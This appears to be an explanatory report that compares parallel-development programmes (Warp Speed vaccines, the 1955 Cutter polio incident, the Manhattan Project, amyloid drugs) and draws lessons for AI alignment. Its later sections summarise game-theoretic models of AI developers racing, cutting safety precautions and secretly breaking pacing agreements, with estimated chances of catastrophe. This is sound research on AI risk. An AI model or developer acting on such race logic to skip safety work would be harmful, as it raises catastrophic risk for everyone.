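The government paid for most of this in two ways. It covered companies' costs as they arose ("push" funding) and promised to buy doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine ("pull" funding). D'Souza and colleagues use an example to show why push funding is better for backing vaccines that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose two vaccines each cost $1 billion to develop, and one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. To attract the company with the weaker vaccine by a prize alone, the government must offer $10 billion, and it must offer the same to the other company. It should then expect to pay $6 billion, while paying both companies' costs directly would take $2 billion.

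Ahuja and colleagues recommend paying companies most of the money up front and holding back enough to keep them serious. Pfizer took only a purchase contract. The Dispatch's *The Latest in the Global Race for a COVID Vaccine* also describes Janssen's contract as purchase-only, but Janssen had received development money in an earlier award.

A company that has already recovered most of its costs loses less when its vaccine fails, so it probably has less reason to hide bad results. The purchase contracts gave companies more reason to hide them, because they paid only if the vaccine succeeded.

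### Who could refuse

The decision to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, not to the managers of Operation Warp Speed. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA may authorise an unlicensed product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA set a higher standard for COVID-19 vaccines. It asked for phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner", enough information about manufacturing, and a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases. Half of the participants had to be followed for at least two months after their last dose.

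Other people could also slow or stop a candidate. Outside advisers reviewed the evidence in public before the FDA decided whether to authorise a vaccine, and another committee advised on who should receive each one. Independent boards monitored the trials, and AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for about seven weeks in the autumn of 2020 after a participant fell seriously ill. In September nine companies, including all those behind the six candidates, pledged to seek authorisation only after phase 3 had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Such a promise reassures each company that a rival won't get ahead by testing less, although nothing enforced this one.

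The FDA was not fully separate from the programme. It belongs to the health department, which was running Operation Warp Speed, and its staff advised the companies during the trials. In the autumn the White House held up the guidance containing the two-month rule, and the FDA made the standard public in a briefing for its advisers. Its independence came largely from having published its conditions before any company had results.

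The first two vaccines passed easily, with about 95 percent efficacy each, but the trials could not have found every harm. In early use, Pfizer's vaccine caused about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses. At that rate, a trial that gave 20,000 people two doses each would average fewer than half a case, and the companies had excluded people with a history of such reactions. The rare blood clots from Janssen's vaccine also came to light only after authorisation. Watching for harm after release was therefore part of the safety system, and it worked because regulators could restrict a vaccine already in use.

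### The Cutter incident of 1955

Polio paralysed thousands of American children a year in the early 1950s. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, and a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for a 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million schoolchildren. The charity also ordered 27 million doses for $9 million before it knew the results, so that vaccine would be ready if the trial succeeded, and the government took the same financial risk in 2020.

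| Date in 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Researchers announced that the vaccine worked. Federal advisers met for a couple of hours and recommended licences, which the health secretary signed that day for Eli Lilly, Parke-Davis, Wyeth, Pitman-Moore and Cutter Laboratories |
| 25–26 April | Doctors in Chicago and California reported paralysis in recently vaccinated children, often in the limb that had received the injection |
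| 27 April | Cutter recalled its vaccine at the request of the Surgeon General, the head of the public health service |
| 7 May | The Surgeon General suspended the whole vaccination programme |
| Mid-May onwards | The government rechecked the manufacturers and gradually released vaccine again, under stricter rules |

Cutter had shipped vaccine that contained live virus. The vaccine specialist Paul Offit later estimated that it gave about 40,000 children mild polio, permanently paralysed 51 vaccinated children and killed 5. The children also infected relatives and neighbours, of whom 113 were paralysed and 5 died. Other estimates of the number of people paralysed are around 200.

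Salk expected formaldehyde to kill the virus at a steady rate, so that a manufacturer could calculate how long to treat it. In Cutter's factory, clumps of virus and cell debris seem to have shielded some particles. Manufacturers tested only a small sample of each batch, so they could miss the virus that survived. If a batch averaged one live particle per litre, a half-litre sample would contain none 61 percent of the time, and the batch would pass although thousands of doses came from it.

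In the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested every batch for live virus, and a manufacturer had to produce a run of consecutive batches free of it. The licences of April 1955 dropped both requirements. The government mostly read the companies' paperwork for the batches they wanted to sell, and companies did not have to report failed batches. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches, thrown those away and sold others. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had seen monkeys become paralysed after injections of Cutter's vaccine in 1954, but by most accounts her warning never reached the advisers who recommended the licence.

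Discarding the batches that fail a test and selling the rest repeats the problem of false passes. When a third of batches fail an insensitive test, many of those that pass are probably bad too, and a regulator who sees only the passes can't tell. After the Cutter incident in 1955, the government required larger samples, extra filtering and reports on every batch.

All five manufacturers used the same approach, Salk's method, and all had some trouble killing the virus completely. Some of Wyeth's vaccine also appears to have caused polio, on a smaller scale. Having several suppliers protected the country against a factory fire or a bankruptcy, but offered little protection against a flaw in the method they shared.

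### How far competition was to blame

Competition played a part. Five companies had vaccine ready to ship on the day of the licences, and the charity's order covered only the first children, so a large commercial market would follow. A company that stopped to find out why a third of its batches were failing would have fallen behind the other four. It also had little reason to tell its rivals or the government about the problem.

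But the haste of 12 April came from public pressure, not from the companies. Parents were desperate for a vaccine before the summer polio season, newspapers were calling it a triumph, and officials didn't want to be the ones holding it back. They could have given in to that pressure and still kept the tests of 1954, which would have delayed the vaccine by some weeks. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but held it liable for selling a harmful product. The verdict is consistent with Cutter having broadly followed the government's rules, which were too weak.

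Canada used Salk's vaccine in the same spring as the United States, under similar public demand, and kept vaccinating when the United States stopped. It had no similar outbreak. A Canadian government laboratory retested every batch, but the vaccine also came from a single producer, a non-commercial laboratory at the University of Toronto, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra tests from that of having no competing producers.

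The 1954 trial gives clearer evidence. Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis made the vaccine for it, and both expected to compete for the market afterwards. Their vaccine was triple-tested and is not known to have caused any polio. Weak oversight was therefore probably the main cause of the disaster, and officials probably accepted that weak oversight mainly because of public demand. Competition made it costly for Cutter to correct its own mistake once nobody else was checking.

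## What did the Manhattan Project and less successful programmes show?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had to choose among methods that nobody had made work on an industrial scale, whereas in 2020 the US government could choose among vaccines that companies had already designed. Nelson used the Manhattan Project as an example in his 1959 theory of parallel projects.

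An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split and release particles that split more atoms. The Manhattan Project had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built a working one when the project began. In October 1942 Leslie Groves, the general in charge, asked his scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that they answered "within a factor of ten". Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

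### Five ways to make bomb material

Researchers had identified seven ways of separating uranium-235 by 1941. In May 1942 a committee of scientists compared the three leading ones and the reactor route to plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the committee found no front-runner and recommended preparing all four for full production. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that dropping a method then might mean unknowingly betting on the slower horse.

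The table includes a fifth method that the committee left out. The costs, in dollars of the time, run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Method | Cost | Early standing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant): gas passes through a barrier with tiny holes, and lighter atoms get through slightly faster | $512M | Ranked first by a review in late 1942 | Supplied partly enriched uranium from early 1945 |
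| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12 plant): magnets bend the paths of lighter atoms more | $478M | The same review wanted only a small plant | Did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Plutonium from reactors (Hanford) | $390M | The company that would build the plant thought success by 1945 unlikely | Supplied the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50 plant): lighter atoms drift towards the hot wall of a column | $16M | Passed over several times | Joined the project in 1944 as a first stage |
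| Centrifuge: spinning gas pushes heavier atoms outwards | Not listed separately | One of the four in May 1942 | Lost its place in November 1942 |

Brookings puts the cost of the whole project at $1.89 billion, and the Department of Energy gives about $2.2 billion. The three uranium plants account for a little over half of Brookings' total. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 percent. Exploring several bomb designs therefore cost far less than building several factories. Groves accepted the cost of the factories because he valued time more than money.

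The rankings of the uranium enrichment methods kept changing. In the autumn of 1942 the scientists' committee considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, but Conant dissuaded it. A few weeks later a review committee under Warren Lewis, an engineer at MIT, judged that gaseous diffusion had "the best overall chance of success", as quoted by the Y-12 National Security Complex. The reviewers doubted that the electromagnetic method would ever produce enough uranium to matter. Conant argued for the electromagnetic method because a diffusion plant would deliver nothing until all of it was running, and the two sides compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant. By late summer 1943 Groves had doubled that plant and reduced gaseous diffusion to making feed material for it.

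The Manhattan Project abandoned centrifuge enrichment because the machines' parts kept failing at high speed. The Department of Energy's history dates the cancellation to November 1942, but a separate department account says limited research continued until January 1944. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, so the decision was right for a wartime deadline but would have been a mistake for a programme with twenty years.

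### From rivals to stages

By the spring of 1944 both uranium plants were in trouble. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the electromagnetic plant's magnets, and the plant's first four units began running together four months late. Nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion, and even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then drew Groves's attention to thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. The project's leaders had rejected it in 1942 because they thought it would take too long to contribute. Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before sending it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, although Abelson's own plant had 100 columns. By April 1945 uranium was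 going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route to the bomb. By later estimates, thermal diffusion brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by only about a week, so most of the benefit probably came from joining the two big plants. But the thermal diffusion plant cost less than 1 percent of the project's total, and Groves could not have known in advance that the other methods would recover.

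Lenfle's main point is that theories of parallel development treat the approaches as fixed at the start and the manager's job as picking a winner. Groves and Oppenheimer also added an approach, combined rivals and moved resources between them. They could combine the uranium methods because each took in uranium and produced slightly richer uranium, so one plant's output could feed the next whatever method had produced it. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined in this way, and the project had to carry both through to the end.

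### Two bomb designs

Los Alamos worked on two main designs. In the gun design, a conventional charge fires one piece of material into another. The principle was familiar from artillery, and the laboratory expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. In the implosion design, explosives surround a core and squeeze it inwards, which nobody had done as symmetrically as the design required. Oppenheimer gave the gun first priority and assigned a small group to implosion as a backup. A still smaller group studied a fusion bomb, although everyone expected it to come too late for the war.

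Most of the laboratory's early effort went into a gun-type plutonium bomb, because a working design could have been adapted to uranium with minor changes. The first reactor-made plutonium arrived in April 1944. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so a gun would be too slow and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements had confirmed the result by July. This left the project without a workable design for a plutonium bomb, and it had too little uranium for the gun design.

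Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In case the measurements were wrong, he also told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to the plutonium gun without losing more than another month. The switch was possible because the backup group had been working on implosion since 1943 and already had useful results. It was still difficult because the implosion experiments lacked theory, suitable instruments and an established organisation (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019, *Experimenting in the Unknown*).

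Rankings also changed for smaller choices. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plants, first ranked helium as the best reactor coolant and water fourth, then chose water within months. Its first choice for extracting the plutonium was lanthanum fluoride, with bismuth phosphate in reserve. Bismuth phosphate became the main process, and DuPont used lanthanum fluoride for a later step in which it worked better. Skilled people with access to the evidence made all these rankings, and most of the rankings lasted less than two years.

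### Which bomb the scientists tested

Los Alamos detonated the implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Groves had been reluctant to approve the test because it would use up scarce plutonium. The explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. The Army dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki on 9 August.

Los Alamos never set off a uranium gun bomb before the Army dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Department of Energy's *Gun-Type Design* gives three reasons: the design was simple, the success of the harder implosion design suggested that the gun design would work, and enriched uranium was scarce. The implosion design succeeded at Trinity only three weeks before Hiroshima, so that success probably just confirmed a decision the scientists had already made. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* also mentions field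 tests with prototypes. *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020) adds that the laboratory tested every component and ran small experiments showing that the material would react explosively. Carr, the laboratory's historian, calls the result a "mathematical certainty". That is probably too strong, but a full test would have consumed nearly all the enriched uranium the project had made.

It was reasonable to test the implosion design and not the gun design, because the scientists could predict how the gun would behave from its parts but could not do that for implosion. But all of these tests were meant to show whether the bomb would explode. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed Trinity, explained that nobody wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory, where a failure would lose the element of surprise and might give the enemy the bomb's material. *The Hiroshima Do Over* (2012),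 by a historian of nuclear weapons, says that Oppenheimer and Groves had hardly thought about the effects of radiation before the bombings. Fallout from Trinity drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning.

### Fear of a German bomb

American leaders believed that Germany might get the bomb first, so in November 1942 they decided to skip the pilot plants, in which engineers normally find the faults of a new process, and go straight to full-scale factories. The decision later led to breakdowns and redesigns, including the short circuits in the magnets. The main risk was to money and time, as it was in 2020 when the US government paid for vaccine factories during the trials.

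Haste also affected safety. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had the first experimental reactor built under a stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists spent several days checking that the reaction could not run out of control before letting the experiment go ahead. The project's leaders were willing to accept this small delay despite the race.

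Germany was never close to a bomb. Allied investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, because the war against Japan gave its leaders another reason to hurry. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had no bomb, but very few colleagues followed him.

### How early choices fared in military aircraft

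One project may be unusual, so it helps to look at more. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies of military research, most of them by the RAND Corporation. Six of the cases were recent fighter planes. Four of the six ended up with a different engine from the one planned, three with different electronics, and three in a different military role. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role, and a fighter designed for something else turned out to do that plane's job about as well.

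The pattern was similar in 24 weapon systems begun after the war. Only three finished with their first choice of engine, and nine had three or more engines at one time or another. Klein also looked at a dozen airborne radars based on well-known principles. For ten of them, costs after the first full-scale test were several times those before it.

These figures show that plans changed, but not that the first choice was worse than its rivals, since nobody finished all the alternatives and compared them. In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer objected that the designers of a fighter that went through four engines had known from the start that they might use any of them, and had dropped the first because a more urgent aircraft needed it. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems caused less than 30 percent of the overruns in the projects his group at Harvard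 had studied. He blamed most of the rest on optimistic estimates, shortages of money and deliberate changes of plan. Klein replied that he would want much more evidence, and that the fighter with the most urgent programme needed the most changes.

It is more useful for a funder to know how quickly the uncertainty falls. Klein's example was jet engines, which could cost more than $150 million to develop. A preliminary model costing $5–15 million gave a much better forecast than a paper design, and once developers had spent a third to a half of the money, they could usually tell the good engines from the bad ones. Scherer agreed that doubts about whether a design can work shrink early, but he thought that doubts about reliability and usefulness often last until late in the project.

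Alignment depends heavily on reliability, so Scherer's point is a reason to be careful about cutting approaches after small early tests. He also warned that too many alternatives can overload the people who have to choose between them, and that spreading scarce talent has a drawback that doesn't appear in the budget.

### Studying only successes

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because it was a breakthrough. Klein's group studied highly successful firms first because they were more willing to share information. Both choices make it hard to tell whether running several approaches caused the success.

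Suppose that 60 of 100 ambitious programmes run several approaches, 40 run one, and 10 percent of each group succeed. Running several approaches then makes no difference to the chance of success. But a researcher who looks only at the ten successes will find that six ran several approaches, and may conclude that this is the way to succeed. To see that it made no difference, the researcher would need to count the programmes that failed as well, 54 of which ran several approaches.

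From 1946 to 1961, the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Two companies worked in parallel on different ways to carry heat from the reactor to the engines, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Having a second company gave no protection against two problems that affected both designs. Each needed a reactor and a radiation shield light enough for a plane to carry, and by the end long-range missiles had removed much of the reason for wanting a nuclear-powered bomber.

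The German nuclear project relied on heavy water for its reactors, partly because a misleading measurement had put its scientists off graphite, which the Americans used. It never achieved a chain reaction, but it also had a tiny fraction of the American budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much the narrow choice set it back.

The cases above aren't a random sample, and there is no good estimate of how much parallel work raises the success rate of large programmes. The best evidence from the Manhattan Project is that the plutonium gun failed, and the project had a plutonium bomb in 1945 only because a small team had been working on implosion. This is true regardless of how many other programmes succeeded.

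### Amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's research, many candidate treatments relied on the same hypothesis. Amyloid is a protein that forms deposits, called plaques, in the brains of people with the disease. From the early 1990s, the leading theory was that amyloid build-up sets off the damage, so companies tried to prevent the build-up or clear it away.

Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 413 Alzheimer's trials of all kinds between 2002 and 2012. The trials tested 244 compounds, and one won approval, a success rate of 0.4 percent. Not all of those compounds targeted amyloid. The table lists 15 well-known ones that did and reached large late-stage trials.

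| What the drug does | Drugs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces production of amyloid | Tarenflurbil, semagacestat, verubecestat, lanabecestat, atabecestat, umibecestat, elenbecestat | All failed, and several made patients' thinking worse |
| Keeps amyloid from clumping | Tramiprosate | Failed |
| Binds to amyloid so that the body can clear it (antibodies) | Bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab, gantenerumab | No clear benefit |
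| Binds to amyloid so that the body can clear it (antibodies) | Aducanumab, lecanemab, donanemab | Approved in the US, with modest or disputed benefits |

Eleven of these drugs had failed by September 2019. Suppose a funder had begun with a 50 percent belief in the hypothesis and thought each drug had an independent one-in-three chance of working if the hypothesis was true. Eleven failures would have cut that belief to about 1 percent, and the funder would have stopped. Three years later, lecanemab succeeded in a trial of 1,795 people.

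The calculation is wrong because, even if the hypothesis was true, the failures weren't independent. Many of the early drugs removed little plaque. In some trials a sizeable minority of participants had no amyloid build-up, and many of the others were already too ill to benefit. Lecanemab and donanemab cleared much more plaque, and their makers used scans or other tests to choose people in the early stages of the disease. A run of failures can therefore mean that the shared idea is wrong, or that everyone is making the same mistake in testing it.

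The successes were small. After 18 months, people on lecanemab had declined 27 percent less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Many neurologists doubt that patients or their families would notice the difference. About 13 percent of people on lecanemab had brain swelling, as did about 24 percent of those on donanemab. The shared assumption in the earlier example was either true or false, so it limited the chance of success. Here the assumption seems to have been partly true, and it limited how much any of the drugs could help.

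The field was also slow to diversify. In 2019 Sharon Begley reported for the health news site STAT that more than two dozen scientists had told her that supporters of the amyloid theory kept other ideas out of leading journals and grant programmes. Some of these scientists had lost funding, so they were not neutral, but their account fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing teams choose projects that are too similar.

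Clearing plaque also became a substitute for the outcome patients cared about. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared plaque, although one of its two large trials had failed and nearly all the FDA's outside advisers had rejected the evidence. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024.

### What alignment research has in common with them

Alignment researchers face conditions like those of 1942, with several methods unproven at scale, a possible deadline and too few experts. Developers could combine some of the approaches, so a proposal that began as a rival could become one stage of a larger process, as thermal diffusion did. This would be harder than combining Groves's plants, because those all handled the same material and a developer can't measure how much alignment one method has added before applying the next.

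Nobody in alignment has Groves's authority. He could order a new plant built in a few months, and Oppenheimer could move a whole laboratory to another problem. Alignment has several funders and a few competing companies, and none of them can reassign the others' staff. A large organisation under one management, such as Resolution, could move its own staff this way on a smaller scale. A funder without that power can still copy the most important decision at Los Alamos, which was to keep a small team working on the backup before anyone needed it.

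Alignment differs most from these programmes in how researchers can test their work. Manhattan Project scientists could measure the enrichment of a sample and see whether a bomb exploded. Alzheimer's researchers had a slower test, but their trials eventually showed which drugs, such as lecanemab, slowed the decline. Alignment researchers have no such final trial for systems much more capable than today's, so if they share a mistaken way of testing, they may never get a result that reveals it.

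Failure is also more harmful in AI alignment. When a magnet short-circuited, Groves sent its coils back to the manufacturer. A developer that releases a dangerous system because its alignment method failed may not be able to repair the damage. Partial success is less useful too. Slowing a disease by a quarter helps patients, but removing a quarter of a capable system's dangerous behaviour may leave the chance of a catastrophe almost unchanged.

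## When does competition make it pay to release before testing is finished?

A developer that can't undo the harm from an unsafe system has a strong reason to finish its tests, but competition gives it a reason to release early. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice, in which each developer does what is best for itself given what the others do. The models can show which conditions lead to premature release, but not how often it happens, because nearly all the numbers in them are assumptions.

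### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Later work on AI races often starts from this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its system works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise the system causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

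A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team's own success is therefore worth e more to it than a rival's.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its system works 90 percent of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. If the other team does the same, each wins half the time again and has an expected payoff of only 0.45, but each can still gain by lowering its safety level further.

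The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that cut its level to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would expect 0.243, so neither gains by changing its level. Half of these races end in disaster, and both teams expect half of what they would with full precautions.

In general, teams that don't know anyone's capability choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, but cutting precautions still improves its chances by the same amount. When μ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

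Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by at least the size of the gap. The extra risk isn't worth taking if the leader's safety level is no higher than the gap divided by e, so the leader chooses exactly that level. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

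Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between teams or doubling the importance of skill removes the danger when no team has any information, and reduces it in the other two cases. Information always increases the danger here, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a specific reason to cut corners.

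Adding teams can lower the risk. When e = 0.5, μ = 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Beliefs about the prize may matter as much as the prize itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that leading decision-makers appear to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future, and that this belief shapes competition even if it is false. In the model, such a belief pushes e towards 1. Governments may hold the same belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that if the United States and China compete for global dominance through AI, both may weaken their safety practices and the rules behind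 them. It adds that China does not yet seem set on such a race.

### When a shared danger slows the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once and can't react to the others. Real companies can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. It followed a September 2026 call for pacing by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

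At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety work can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause because the systems that created it still exist. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

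Before that, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would cost racing firms as much as the actual hazard does. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with time measured so that a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time.

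| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Can pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable | Above 1 |

Whether racing pays depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of keeping level with the threshold. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing pays better even for the two firms jointly. The second is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is higher because the firm loses its own growth and the rival doesn't slow in return. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above this second cutoff. Faster safety progress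 lowers both cutoffs.

In the middle case, firms may race although both would prefer not to. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level at the threshold get 0.40 each (per unit of current profit) if they pace and 0.345 if they race. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing on. So neither firm wants to slow down first unless it expects the other to follow.

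When pacing holds, the leading firm waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety improves. Pacing can fail if capabilities are already far above the threshold when the firms start, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit and expose them to too much danger in the meantime. So two firms that would keep an agreement if they started today may both break it if they start in three years.

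The firms in the model also know the hazard. A real developer has to estimate it, and will race if its estimate is below the lower cutoff, whatever the true hazard is.

### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model by assuming that a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm that has agreed to pace its development can then race in secret until its rival sees the result. A longer lag lets it build a larger lead, which the rival can't erase by racing afterwards.

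In the example above, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, cheating is worth 0.345 when the rival notices at once, 0.38 when it takes 0.3 units of time to notice, and 0.40 when it takes 0.61. Pacing is also worth 0.40, so the agreement fails if the rival takes longer than about 0.61 to notice. These units have no fixed length in months, so this figure can't be used to work out how quickly companies need to report.

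The lag makes no difference in the other two cases. If the hazard is too low, firms race even if they can see everything, and if it is high enough, a firm prefers to pace even against a rival that might be racing. Short lags also don't guarantee restraint, since joint racing is possible at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before release. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals always raises the risk. Each team in that model chooses its precautions only once, after learning where its rivals stand, so it can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can keep responding to each other can use it to check that a rival is keeping its word.

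Checking will be difficult in any case. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise.

### How much faster do rivals go?

Armstrong and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, show the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate it for three companies during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

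Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Companies that move more slowly have more time to build up safety knowledge before each new level of capability, but they also spend longer at each dangerous level.

Each company has two reasons to move faster than the three would choose together. First, every month of head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each company cares only about its own, so it counts just a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

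Gan defines a company's hurdle as the smallest reduction in total hazard for which it will accept one more month of delay. Arriving a month earlier gains a company 0.25 percent from getting its profits sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 percent in total. Since the company counts only a third of the hazard, its hurdle is three times that, or 8.25 percent. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, removes both the race for the prize and the undercounting of the hazard, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent. The 37 months in the table comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own results.

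| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for speed, but each still counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

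The prize and the companies' failure to count all the hazard together raise the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent, but the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the chance to 12 percent, which accounts for 91 percent of the gap. If the companies first start counting all the hazard, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the hazard triples the effect of every private gain, including the prize. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

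The order also matters for policy, because it suggests that weakening either force would slow the race a good deal and that no single percentage describes how much of the problem is due to commercial rivalry.

Under a common rule in this model, companies put almost no computing power into capability research and rely on computers becoming more plentiful. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best one would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule agreed among companies might also conflict with competition law.

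### What the calibration assumes

Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50 percent of their computing on research. The model therefore can't be used to test whether they would. Gan's setting is also part of why the prize plays such a large role, because the other forces in the model are too weak to produce such a high share.

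If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the prize's average share of that gap drops to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes 50 percent a stable choice. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, but these weren't for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

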